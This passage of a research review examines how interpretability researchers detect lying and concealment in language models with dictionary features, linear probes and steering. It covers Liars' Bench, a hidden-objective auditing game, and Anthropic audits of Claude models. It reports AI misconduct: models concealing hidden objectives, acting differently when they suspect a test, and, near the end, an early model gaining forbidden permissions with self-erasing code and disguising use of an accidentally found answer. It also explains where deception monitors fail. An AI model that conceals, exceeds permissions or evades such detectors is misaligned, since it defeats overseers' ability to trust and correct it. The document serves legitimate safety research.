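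These features might detect the instruction instead of the lie. The dishonest prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and a feature for any of these words would flip in the same way. The neutral prompt is only a partial control, because the model would be "honest" and answer "correctly" anyway, whereas "incorrectly" changes the task. Long and colleagues didn't steer with the features or work out what they meant, so their results don't show that the features cause the false answers.

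The accuracy figures could help test whether these features track lying or the instruction to lie. On negated statements, such as one saying that a city is not in a certain country, Llama was right 93 per cent of the time under the honest prompt and 32 per cent under the dishonest one, so it must have been right under both prompts on at least 25 per cent of the statements. In those cases, a feature for lying should be inactive, while a feature for the instruction should still be active. Mistral 7B would be another useful comparison, since it still answered correctly on about 92 per cent of the simple statements when told to deceive. If its features flipped as much as Llama's, they would be tracking the instruction, which the model mostly did not follow.

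### When a label holds only at some strengths

A label can also pass a steering test at one strength and fail at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied this with features for disclaimers, in which a model says that it is only an AI and has no feelings. Disclaimers are easier to detect than lies because they use a few stock phrases. The researchers steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" while asking it questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each strength. For scale, the activation vectors they steered had an average length of about 1,577.

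| Amount of the direction added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies containing a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

The rate of disclaimers fell at both negative and positive strengths, and at +500 the model often replied in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it would not have lowered the rate. A researcher who tested only negative strengths would have concluded that the label was right.

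Part of the change on Qwen was the text breaking down. At +500, only 12 of the 96 replies had a varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases. Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example, because about 89 per cent of replies stayed intact when a similar feature was steered to −200. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent, and the model spoke as "we" in every reply, up from 6 per cent. A search of 50 Qwen features found no other clear case, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its behaviour. How often labels fail like this is therefore still unknown.

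Changing several features together can have effects that changing one does not. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three replaced content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies, including a tomato soup recipe that listed "Vc. 100+" as an ingredient. Random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount did this in 6 of 2,400 replies, and five other sets of three features did it in none of 360, so the damage depended on which features were suppressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, suppressing one feature more strongly did about as much damage as suppressing three.

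None of these experiments involved deception, but they affect how to interpret those that did. When suppressing three features stopped Llama from lying in the hidden-role game, the model may have become unable to say anything coherent about its faction, true or false. Berg and colleagues steered with up to four features at once, and their TruthfulQA scores don't distinguish false answers from broken ones. Checking for repeated words isn't enough, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that such checks detected no broken text in some sets of replies whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. Even steering Qwen along random directions reduced variety by about a third, so it is important to compare results with those from steering with random features.

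### Wrong label, missing feature or no single concept

The studies define deception differently. The table describes each study's criterion using the three elements from Coleman and Kay's stories, with 0 where the criterion does not specify an element.

| Study | What counted as deceptive | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Denying one's faction in a game | + | + | + (fictional players only) |
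| Berg and colleagues | A wrong answer on TruthfulQA | + | 0 | 0 |
| Lim and colleagues | Not revealing a secret string | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and colleagues | A wrong verdict given on request | + | + | − |

The evidence counts against the simplest of the four possible findings, that one feature labelled "deception" is active whenever the model deceives, but it doesn't establish which of the other three is right. The two secrecy features in Qwen look like a small fixed set, but all 100 prompts pose the same task. No study looked for component features such as "believes it false" across different kinds of lie, or measured whether typical lies activate more of them than borderline lies do. Narrow features for secrets, trades and instructions fit the published results best, but the fit is loose because the studies differed in model and dictionary as well as task.

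There are at least three reasons why a feature labelled "deception" might not activate during a lie. First, the label might be wrong, and a feature that tracks lying might have another name. Automatic labelling makes this likely. A feature labelled "articles and linking words" produced confessions, which shows how far a label can be from a feature's effect. Better labels would help only if some feature tracks lying. To find out, researchers could ignore the labels, rank every feature by how well it separates lies from honest statements, and then test the best ones on a different kind of lie.

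The dictionary might instead lack a feature that the model's activations could support. A dictionary can lose a general feature through absorption, or never learn one that is rare in its training text. If so, a linear probe trained on the activations should detect lies that no small group of the dictionary's features can detect, and a different dictionary might recover the missing direction.

Another possible explanation is that the model has no single representation of deception. A probe trained on one kind of lie would then fail on others, however good the dictionary was. Kapelko's experiment is too weak to support this, and the other studies can't test it because each looked for features on only one or two tasks. The inactive features in the hidden-role game are compatible with all three explanations.

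## Whether one deception detector transfers to other kinds of lie

If a language model represented deception along a single direction, a linear probe trained on one kind of lie, such as bluffs, should also detect others, such as cover-ups and false excuses. Researchers can test this without a feature dictionary by training a probe on one kind of lie and measuring its AUROC on another.

Failures are hard to interpret, though. Suppose a model has a perfect direction *d* for deception and a perpendicular direction *r* for an instruction to be dishonest, both of length 1. If every deceptive training text contains both and no honest one contains either, the difference between the averages is *d* + *r*. The probe then does well or badly depending on where the instruction appears in the test:

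| Test | Score of the lies | Score of the honest replies | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tells the model to lie | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The lies are uninstructed, and the honest replies disobey an instruction to lie | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with the instruction represented twice as strongly | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The model has a perfect deception direction in all three rows. Successful transfer can also be misleading, because a probe that measured only *r* would transfer to any other set of instructed lies.

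### Instruction-pair probes

Most recent work builds on the instruction-pair probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They wrote true statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, into the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They fitted a direction that separated the activations under the two instructions, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe could not depend on how the statement ended.

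No training example in this version contains a lie, since the statements are true and the model didn't choose them. Of the three elements in Coleman and Kay's stories, only the intent to deceive could vary across these examples, and only if an instruction is enough to create an intent. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues accept that an instruction is enough, and describe these probes as detecting deceptive intent (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026).

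The probes transferred well at first. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 on a simulated insider trader and on models that deliberately underperform in tests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe for Llama 3.3 70B and reported an AUROC of 0.963 on role-played lies. The probe caught 87 per cent of those lies at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary replies. In later tests, such probes also flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

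### The lies in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is a harder test. It has seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie, so honest mistakes don't count.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The layer-20 results come from the benchmark itself. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe in the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model.

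| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing game | Claims to be something it is not, such as human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Gives a false answer about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Hides a trade based on inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 0.41 | 0.68 |
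| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender-Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning to do so | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Soft-Trigger | Answers falsely when a trigger appears, after fine-tuning to do so | – | – |

The model seems to represent denials of knowledge in the opposite way from ordinary lies at layer 20, but in the same way at layer 40, where insider trading is the exception. The model and training recipe are the same at both layers, so a detector's failure at one layer is weak evidence about whether the model has a general concept of deception.

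Even the AUROC of 0.94 is only slightly better than a detector could achieve by checking whether a reply denies knowledge. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, so such a detector would have an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.899 − 0.068), or about 0.92. The layer-40 probe also caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

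### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They took 16 types from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies, forgery, concealment and partial truths. A language model wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction for each type. They trained a probe for Gemma 2 9B on each pair of instructions and tested it on ten datasets.

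The generic instruction pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small set of separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained far more information about the labels than the transferred probes used.

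The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on the same data. If all 16 probes had a true AUC of 0.72, and chance variation in the sample had a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the 16 scores would still average about 0.77. The researchers also did not have to name the matching type in advance, so a "forgery" probe that happened to do well on insider trading would have counted as the match.

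Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes again on the other. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent by chance, so the differences between probes are mostly real. But this doesn't show that the type of deception explains the differences.

The second check, which is more relevant, used a newly generated dataset for each type. The matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, where random ranking would give about 3, and it beat the generic probe in 12. This is decent evidence that type matters somewhat, although the new datasets also used instructions to deceive, and many probes did well on several of them.

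Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated. Overt lies fell into a looser group with bluffs, concealment and partial truths. A partial truth is close to a palter, in which the speaker believes the statement. If the probes' directions depended mainly on whether the speaker believes the statement, as a linguist might expect, overt lies should have been closer to white lies than to partial truths.

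The choice of instruction pair explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect kinds of intent, but the probes could equally be detecting the instructions. In one example, the prompt tells the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect its reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about a software problem before two crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. That answer departs from the assigned role, as in the lower rows of the first table.

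### General and specific directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have both a general direction for truthfulness and specific ones. They built datasets of five types of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two other datasets. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie because it violates the user's expectation.

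The failure on the second set is partly due to how lying is defined. If lying requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, someone who says something true and believes it isn't lying. A probe trained with these reversed labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, as expected if it had learned to treat truth as deception.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that the single-type probes had failed to find it. The combined probe's success on the reversed set is surprising. If the layer represented only the truth of the statement and the instruction, each along its own direction, no weighted sum of the two could rank falsehoods higher under ordinary prompts and truths higher under the reversed set's prompt. The activations must also contain something else, perhaps whether the statement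 matches what the user expects.

A direction that detects every kind of lie need not represent a single concept. Suppose three kinds of lie have perpendicular directions *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, each active only for its own kind. A probe along *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ detects all three, even though the model represents nothing common to them. Ying and colleagues mention a similar possibility.

They also looked for directions specific to one type of falsehood. They first found five general directions, removing each from the activations before looking for the next, and then removed directions that only some of the datasets shared. What remained could still be used to identify falsehoods of one type, but accuracy on the others was close to chance. The five general directions may not be five separate representations. As with *cat* and *happy*, the best direction for measuring a concept can differ from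 the one that represents it, so removing a probe's direction can leave part of the concept behind.

Ying and colleagues estimated how the datasets shared directions and found that most of the weight was on directions shared by three to six datasets, rather than by all of them or only one. This is close to family resemblance, in which members share overlapping features but no feature is common to all, although some directions did work for every dataset.

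The general direction worked less well for steering the model than for detecting deception. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues steered along each direction and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's on factual questions. On average, specific directions multiplied this ratio by about 1.05, and the general one by about 0.93. These effects are tiny, and the comparison favours the specific directions because most of them came from factual statements. The specific direction for agreeing with the user lowered the ratio more than the general one did. An auditor may be able to use a general direction to detect deception but not to make the model more honest.

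### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Auditors mainly worry about deception that nobody asked for, but most training examples are of instructed deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The scenarios for spontaneous deception gave Llama a fact and an incentive to hide or misstate it, and another language model judged whether Llama had done so.

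The spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A cosine of 0.52 means about 27 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so the two fabrication directions overlap substantially, but most of each is separate.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest replies. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89 per cent on spontaneous deception, compared with 93 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The example with *d* and *r* predicts this asymmetry. Spontaneous deception involves no instruction to deceive, so a probe trained on it has to use *d*, which is also present in instructed deception. A probe trained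 on instructed deception can rely partly on *r*, which is absent from spontaneous deception.

The finer distinction between fabricating and omitting hardly transferred from instructed to spontaneous cases. Probes trained on instructed examples recognised 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, although they classified nearly all honest replies correctly. This is evidence against a small, fixed set of components of deception that works in both settings, at least along the directions these probes found.

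The instructed directions worked better for steering, even on the spontaneous scenarios. Adding the instructed direction there raised the average fabrication rating from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60). But steering is imprecise here, since random directions of the same size also turned 35 per cent of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 97 per cent for the instructed direction.

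### Lie type, depth and dictionary features

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions, and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The best type of lie to train on depended on the dataset. For probes about a fifth of the way through Mistral Small's layers, exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for denials of knowledge. A mixture of all three was never the best. Using deeper layers raised the score on the convincing game from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered it on harm-pressure choice from 0.64 to 0.31.

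Training one probe on several kinds of lie worked for Ying and colleagues, but they tested it only on those same kinds. The evidence is mixed for kinds of lie left out of training. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on every dataset except the one being tested scored 0.85. Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples and didn't test whether the differences they found were statistically significant.

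They also compared dictionary features with ordinary dense activations, using Gemma 2 27B and a public dictionary of 131,072 features. The first two results columns show logistic probes trained on other lies. The last two show probes trained on part of the same dataset, using the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

| Dataset | Dense, other lies | Dictionary, other lies | Dense, same dataset | Dictionary, same dataset |
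| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender-Secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The dictionary preserved nearly all the information that the dense probes used, but probes trained on its features transferred no better. If the dictionary had contained a clean feature for deception, one might have expected the probe to use it and do well on every dataset. However, the probes could draw on all 131,072 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much deception a handful of features could detect. Gemma 2 27B also isn't one of the four models that generated the benchmark's lies, so it was presumably processing another model's replies and may not have encoded the answers that those replies contradicted.

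Moustafa and colleagues found AUROCs of about 0.14 on denials of knowledge in Mistral Small. They conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way from direct fabrications. A less dramatic explanation is that the probe learned to associate confident claims with lying and modest ones with honesty. Most lies in this dataset are modest claims, some version of "I don't know".

### One direction for knowledge and one for personas

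Al Zami and colleagues tried to build a detector from two directions, without using any examples of lies. To find the first, a *knowledge direction*, they wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. They gave the model the same prewritten reply to every question, a statement that it did not know the answer. The direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. The wording of the reply can't affect it, because it is the same for both sets.

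The second is a *persona direction*, the model's average activation when playing deceptive roles minus its average when playing honest ones. The deceptive roles include a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and the honest ones include a fact checker and a whistleblower. Al Zami and colleagues took these roles from earlier work and added ten more, including an "amnesiac witness" who falsely denies knowing things.

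At the middle layer, the extended persona direction transferred better than probes trained on single datasets in three of four models (0.92 against 0.73 in Llama). In Qwen it transferred worse (0.45 against 0.56), even after a prompt change made Qwen stay in role far more often.

Part of this success came from the wording. A persona direction built only from the ten new roles detected the words "I do not know", whether or not they were true. It flagged 88 per cent of the lies in the knowledge report and none of the honest claims to know, but it also flagged 95 per cent of the honest denials of knowledge.

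To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with identical wording. In Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of the same sentence. For the other models they used the closest equivalent, which in Gemma was an identical opening sentence. They also scored 1,000 random directions, and the last column gives the score that only 2.5 per cent of them exceeded.

| Model | Lies | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
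| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 494 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The persona direction did no better than the best random directions. The knowledge direction clearly beat them in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where there were few lies to test. The lies and honest denials are still answers to different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly measure the kind of question. In Llama, an ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer did about as well (0.78).

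Results on other tests were mixed. On the Gender-Secret model, the knowledge direction scored 0.86 in the Llama version, just above the random limit of 0.82, and 0.44 in the Mistral version. On a separate set of Gemma's lies it scored 0.24, meaning it usually ranked honest replies above lies. On the datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could test, the sum of the two directions would have come 16th of 30 in a public lie-detection competition, and an instruction-pair probe would have come fifth.

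### Are these the belief and intent elements of a lie?

The two directions seem to correspond to two of Coleman and Kay's elements. The knowledge direction could correspond to the speaker's belief that the statement is false, because a model that knows an answer should believe that "I don't know" is false. The deceptive-persona direction could correspond to the intent to deceive. If so, adding the two directions would resemble the weighted sum that fitted human judgements, in which the speaker's belief that the statement is false counted most.

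Whether a model knows the answer can identify its lies only when the replies are identical, because a model that knows the answer is lying if it denies knowing but honest if it says it knows. Consistent with this, when Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of Llama's knowledge direction that responded to the wording of a denial, the direction's score stayed at 0.79 on identical replies but fell from 0.87 to 0.35 on the whole dataset.

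A weighted sum can still work on this dataset because nearly all of its lies are false denials of knowledge. If a reply gets one point when the model knows the answer and one when it denies knowing, these lies score 2, while honest denials and honest claims to know score 1. A false claim to know would score 0, below every honest reply. The detector is therefore adding a signal for knowledge to a signal for wording, which is enough to detect false denials but not the opposite mismatch between what a model says and what it believes.

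Coleman and Kay's belief element also covers much more than whether the speaker has an answer. A seller who says that the brakes are sound may know their condition whether she is lying or telling the truth, so a direction for having an answer wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Whenever a model falsely says that it doesn't know, the statement is both false and believed false, so these experiments can't separate belief from falsity.

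The directions match intent even less well. With the knowledge report left out, the direction that transferred best in Llama was built by contrasting flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics, and used no deceptive roles (0.94, against 0.92 for the extended persona direction). This suggests that these directions partly measure a manner of speaking. In a small steering test, Llama disclosed an awkward fact 48 per cent of the time without the extended persona direction and 20 per cent with it, but adding the direction also made the replies take on the manner of the deceptive roles.

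Adding knowledge to the persona direction left transfer about the same in Llama, improved it slightly in Mistral and reduced it in Gemma. These results give no sign that belief matters most, as it does in English speakers' judgements, but Al Zami and colleagues weighted the two equally instead of fitting the weights.

### Transfer across languages

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on English lies about capital cities told by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, and tested the probe in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It separated lies from honest answers perfectly in all four languages (AUC 1.0). The prompts that elicited lies were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones to the same length, and the result didn't change.

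It is doubtful that the probe detected deception. The model lied because the prompt told it to. In Nyoma's similar tests within English, the lies came from a prompt about playing a fiction game, while the honest answers followed direct questions. A probe that detected only "this is a game" would also score perfectly in every language. When Nyoma trained on one format and tested on another, a bluffing game, the average AUC within the same model family was 0.87, which is better evidence of something shared. But when Nyoma added the padding, transfer from Qwen to another small model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

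The experiment also can't show whether the model represents lying the way speakers of each language judge it. Unlike English speakers, Mandarin speakers gave more weight to whether a statement was false than to whether the speaker believed it, but Nyoma's lies were all false statements that also contradicted the model's beliefs. A test would need honest mistakes and accidentally true lies in both languages.

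### When the probe is at fault

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether failed transfer comes from what probes happen to learn in training. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and answer questions that the model gets right as an ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes distinguished the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. The researchers then placed both answers after the *same* character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away.

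They also built a test in which following instructions conflicts with telling the truth. The task is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
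| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple true and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The bottom row is the researchers' own probe. It has the same basic design as the one above it, but its training data include questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Both the right and the wrong answer appear after this instruction, labelled by whether they are correct. In these examples the false answer follows the instruction and is also more probable under the model, so the probe can't use disobedience or low probability as a sign of falsehood. This corresponds to breaking the link between *d* and *r* in the example at the start of this section. The new probe scored at least 0.90 on the character tests in three models.

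This is strong evidence that some failures of transfer came from the earlier probes, which missed a direction in the activations that worked across all 15 characters. The perfect score in the last column is less impressive, because the researchers designed the training data with that kind of test in mind. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known confounds, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

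The new probe also detects something narrower than deception. Its training labels depend only on whether an answer is correct, and the character tests use only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so a false answer always contradicts what the model would normally say. The tests count a flat-earther character who sincerely denies that the Earth is round as lying, and they include no replies that mislead with a true statement. The repaired transfer is therefore evidence for a general direction for statements that the assistant itself takes to be false, which is close to the element of false belief. It leaves open whether the model has a general direction for the intent to deceive.

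## What audits of deceptive and released models found with dictionary features

Investigators auditing a model have to decide whether something is wrong with it, often without knowing what to look for, whereas probe tests use lies that researchers have already labelled. Researchers have practised auditing on models with a planted secret, and Anthropic has used dictionary features to examine several Claude models before release.

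### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to have a hidden objective for others to find. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores their replies. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

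Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model. The three teams that could study its activations and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not discover it. The successful teams' methods included dictionary features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to elicit the objective.

The features that pointed to the model's hidden objective were about biases in reward models, so they suggested what the objective was. A general deception feature could at most have shown that something was hidden. But the model was trained on many documents about its objective, which gave the dictionary a distinctive topic to represent. A model that acquired a similar objective without training on such documents might not have a comparable feature. The teams could also find the documents by searching the training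 data, so the auditing game doesn't show that they needed the features.

### Comparing concealment with confession

Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) made a public version of this model from Llama 3.3 70B. An independent researcher then used it for a small follow-up with 3,573 pairs of replies. In each pair, the replies answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The researcher averaged the activations over each reply, passed the average through a public sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, and tested whether each feature's activation differed between the concealing and confessing replies.

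Forty-three features remained significantly more active for concealment after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. However, one of the five listed as examples has a p-value about six times the corrected threshold, so it shouldn't have passed.

The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations. The two conversations in each pair are identical until the final reply, so including the earlier turns dilutes any difference. If the reply makes up a tenth of the tokens, the difference shrinks to a tenth of its size. The researcher describes the tests as paired, which would cancel out whatever the two conversations share. But the published code runs unpaired tests, which treat variation between conversations as noise, so the diluted difference may have been too small for them to detect.

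Averaging activations across the tokens of a single reply can also hide a feature. Suppose a feature's encoder computes 5 at one token of a 100-token reply and −1 at the other 99. The feature is clearly active at that one token, but for the averaged activations, the encoder computes −0.94 and outputs zero.

The features that survived seem to track evasive wording. One was most active on stock phrases about being designed as a helpful assistant, and another on replies that praise the question and then avoid it. Some of this pattern existed before the deceptive training. For the praise feature, the difference between concealment and confession was 0.040 in the deceptive model and 0.020 in ordinary Llama. For the stock-phrase feature, it was 0.012 in the deceptive model and 0.0015 in ordinary Llama. A third feature showed almost no difference in ordinary Llama.

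The model read prewritten replies in this experiment and wasn't concealing anything itself. The published code leaves out the questions those replies answered. In a separate dataset, the features also showed no difference between replies that exploit reward-model errors and replies that don't. They might therefore help an auditor recognise a denial, but not the behaviour the model is denying.

### Features for awareness of being tested

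Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested the model, describes what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and looked for features whose average activation had changed most between an early version of the model and the final one, rather than starting with a list of suspicious concepts.

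On tests of misconduct, several of the features whose activity had increased most were about fakery, with labels including "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". The search found no features for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out strategic deception. A search for changes would miss a deception feature that was equally active in both versions of the model. It could also miss one active at only a few tokens, which would barely affect the average.

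The growth of the fakery features was a concern because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. The researchers therefore steered the model away from ten dictionary features, one at a time, and from four directions computed from contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested and the second described an ordinary conversation.

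Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do things like delete evidence. In more than 80 per cent of them, it said that it might be in a test. Every steering direction made such remarks less common, and some also led to misconduct, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. Steering away from ten random features produced no misconduct, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the misconduct from the other directions. In another test, with scenarios about financial crime, no steering direction led to misconduct.

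The ten features included some about fakery and fiction, as well as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", but none was simply "this is a test". The auditors were therefore approximating awareness of being tested with several related concepts, which makes the results harder to interpret. Steering a model away from "fake or suspicious content" might make it less suspicious of everything, including a harmful request. Anthropic similarly worries that some directions may mix awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely given what the features seem to represent.

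The features also predicted little of the model's ordinary behaviour. In a set of 1,000 replies from an earlier version, the combined activation of four features distinguished misconduct from good conduct only slightly better than chance when the reply didn't mention a test. So changing a feature can have a clear effect on the model even if the feature accounts for little of what the model does by itself.

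### Omission and role-play in Claude Opus 4.5

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic began with a suspicious reply and used features to interpret it. An automated tester had given an early version of the model fake search results, which the user couldn't see, about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team during a scandal. The model ignored them and gave a cheerful summary of progress in interpretability, as if that was what it had found.

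The dictionary had about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's instructions, was active on the search results. Features for ignoring such text, "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active before and during the reply. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the results as a trick and internally regarded leaving them out as concealment.

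The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The model had been trained to ignore suspicious search results, and the same features were active when it ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. But a feature for holding back thoughts may be active just because the model is leaving something out, whether or not it represents this as deceiving the user. Other evidence gives the second conclusion some support. The researchers had the model write 30 commentaries on the transcript, and in 12 of them it noted that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

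The model may not have lied. If it took the search results to be false, it may have believed its own summary, which would make the reply closer to paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. The reply misled the user by implying that the summary came from the search. The two concealment features detected this, but a detector for statements that the model believes are false could miss it.

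A feature labelled "fraud/deception" was also active on harmless text. It was most active on scams, often ones involving a false identity, and it made words such as "fake" and "disguise" more likely. But it was also active when a user asked the model to play a human character in a harmless exercise. In another case, the prompt told the model to make people think they were speaking to a human, but the feature was already active at an earlier, innocent instruction to write empathetic emails.

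Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but can't rule out that it regarded the role-play as deceptive. Another possibility is that the label is too broad. Fraudsters and actors both pretend to be someone else, and a feature for this pretence would be active for both, even if its strongest examples were all scams. Such a feature would be part of many deceptions, but it would distinguish fraud from theatre only in combination with other features.

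### Cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes using features to monitor training on a large scale. An automated system wrote contrasting examples of concepts such as deception and cheating, and found the features that distinguished the examples. The researchers flagged any training transcript in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent for a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

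This filtering is necessary because a threshold at the top 1 per cent produces many false alarms. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a cover-up and a feature detects every cover-up. Of 100,000 transcripts, the feature would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about one flag in 11 would be correct.

The researchers also studied individual transcripts closely. The table lists four episodes, all from early versions of the model. Three are from sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and one is from training.

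| What the model did | Features active | What the model wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gained forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | Strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | It called its method "sneaky" |
| Used an answer it came across by accident, and disguised this | Avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation | Its error range should be "tight but not implausibly tight" |
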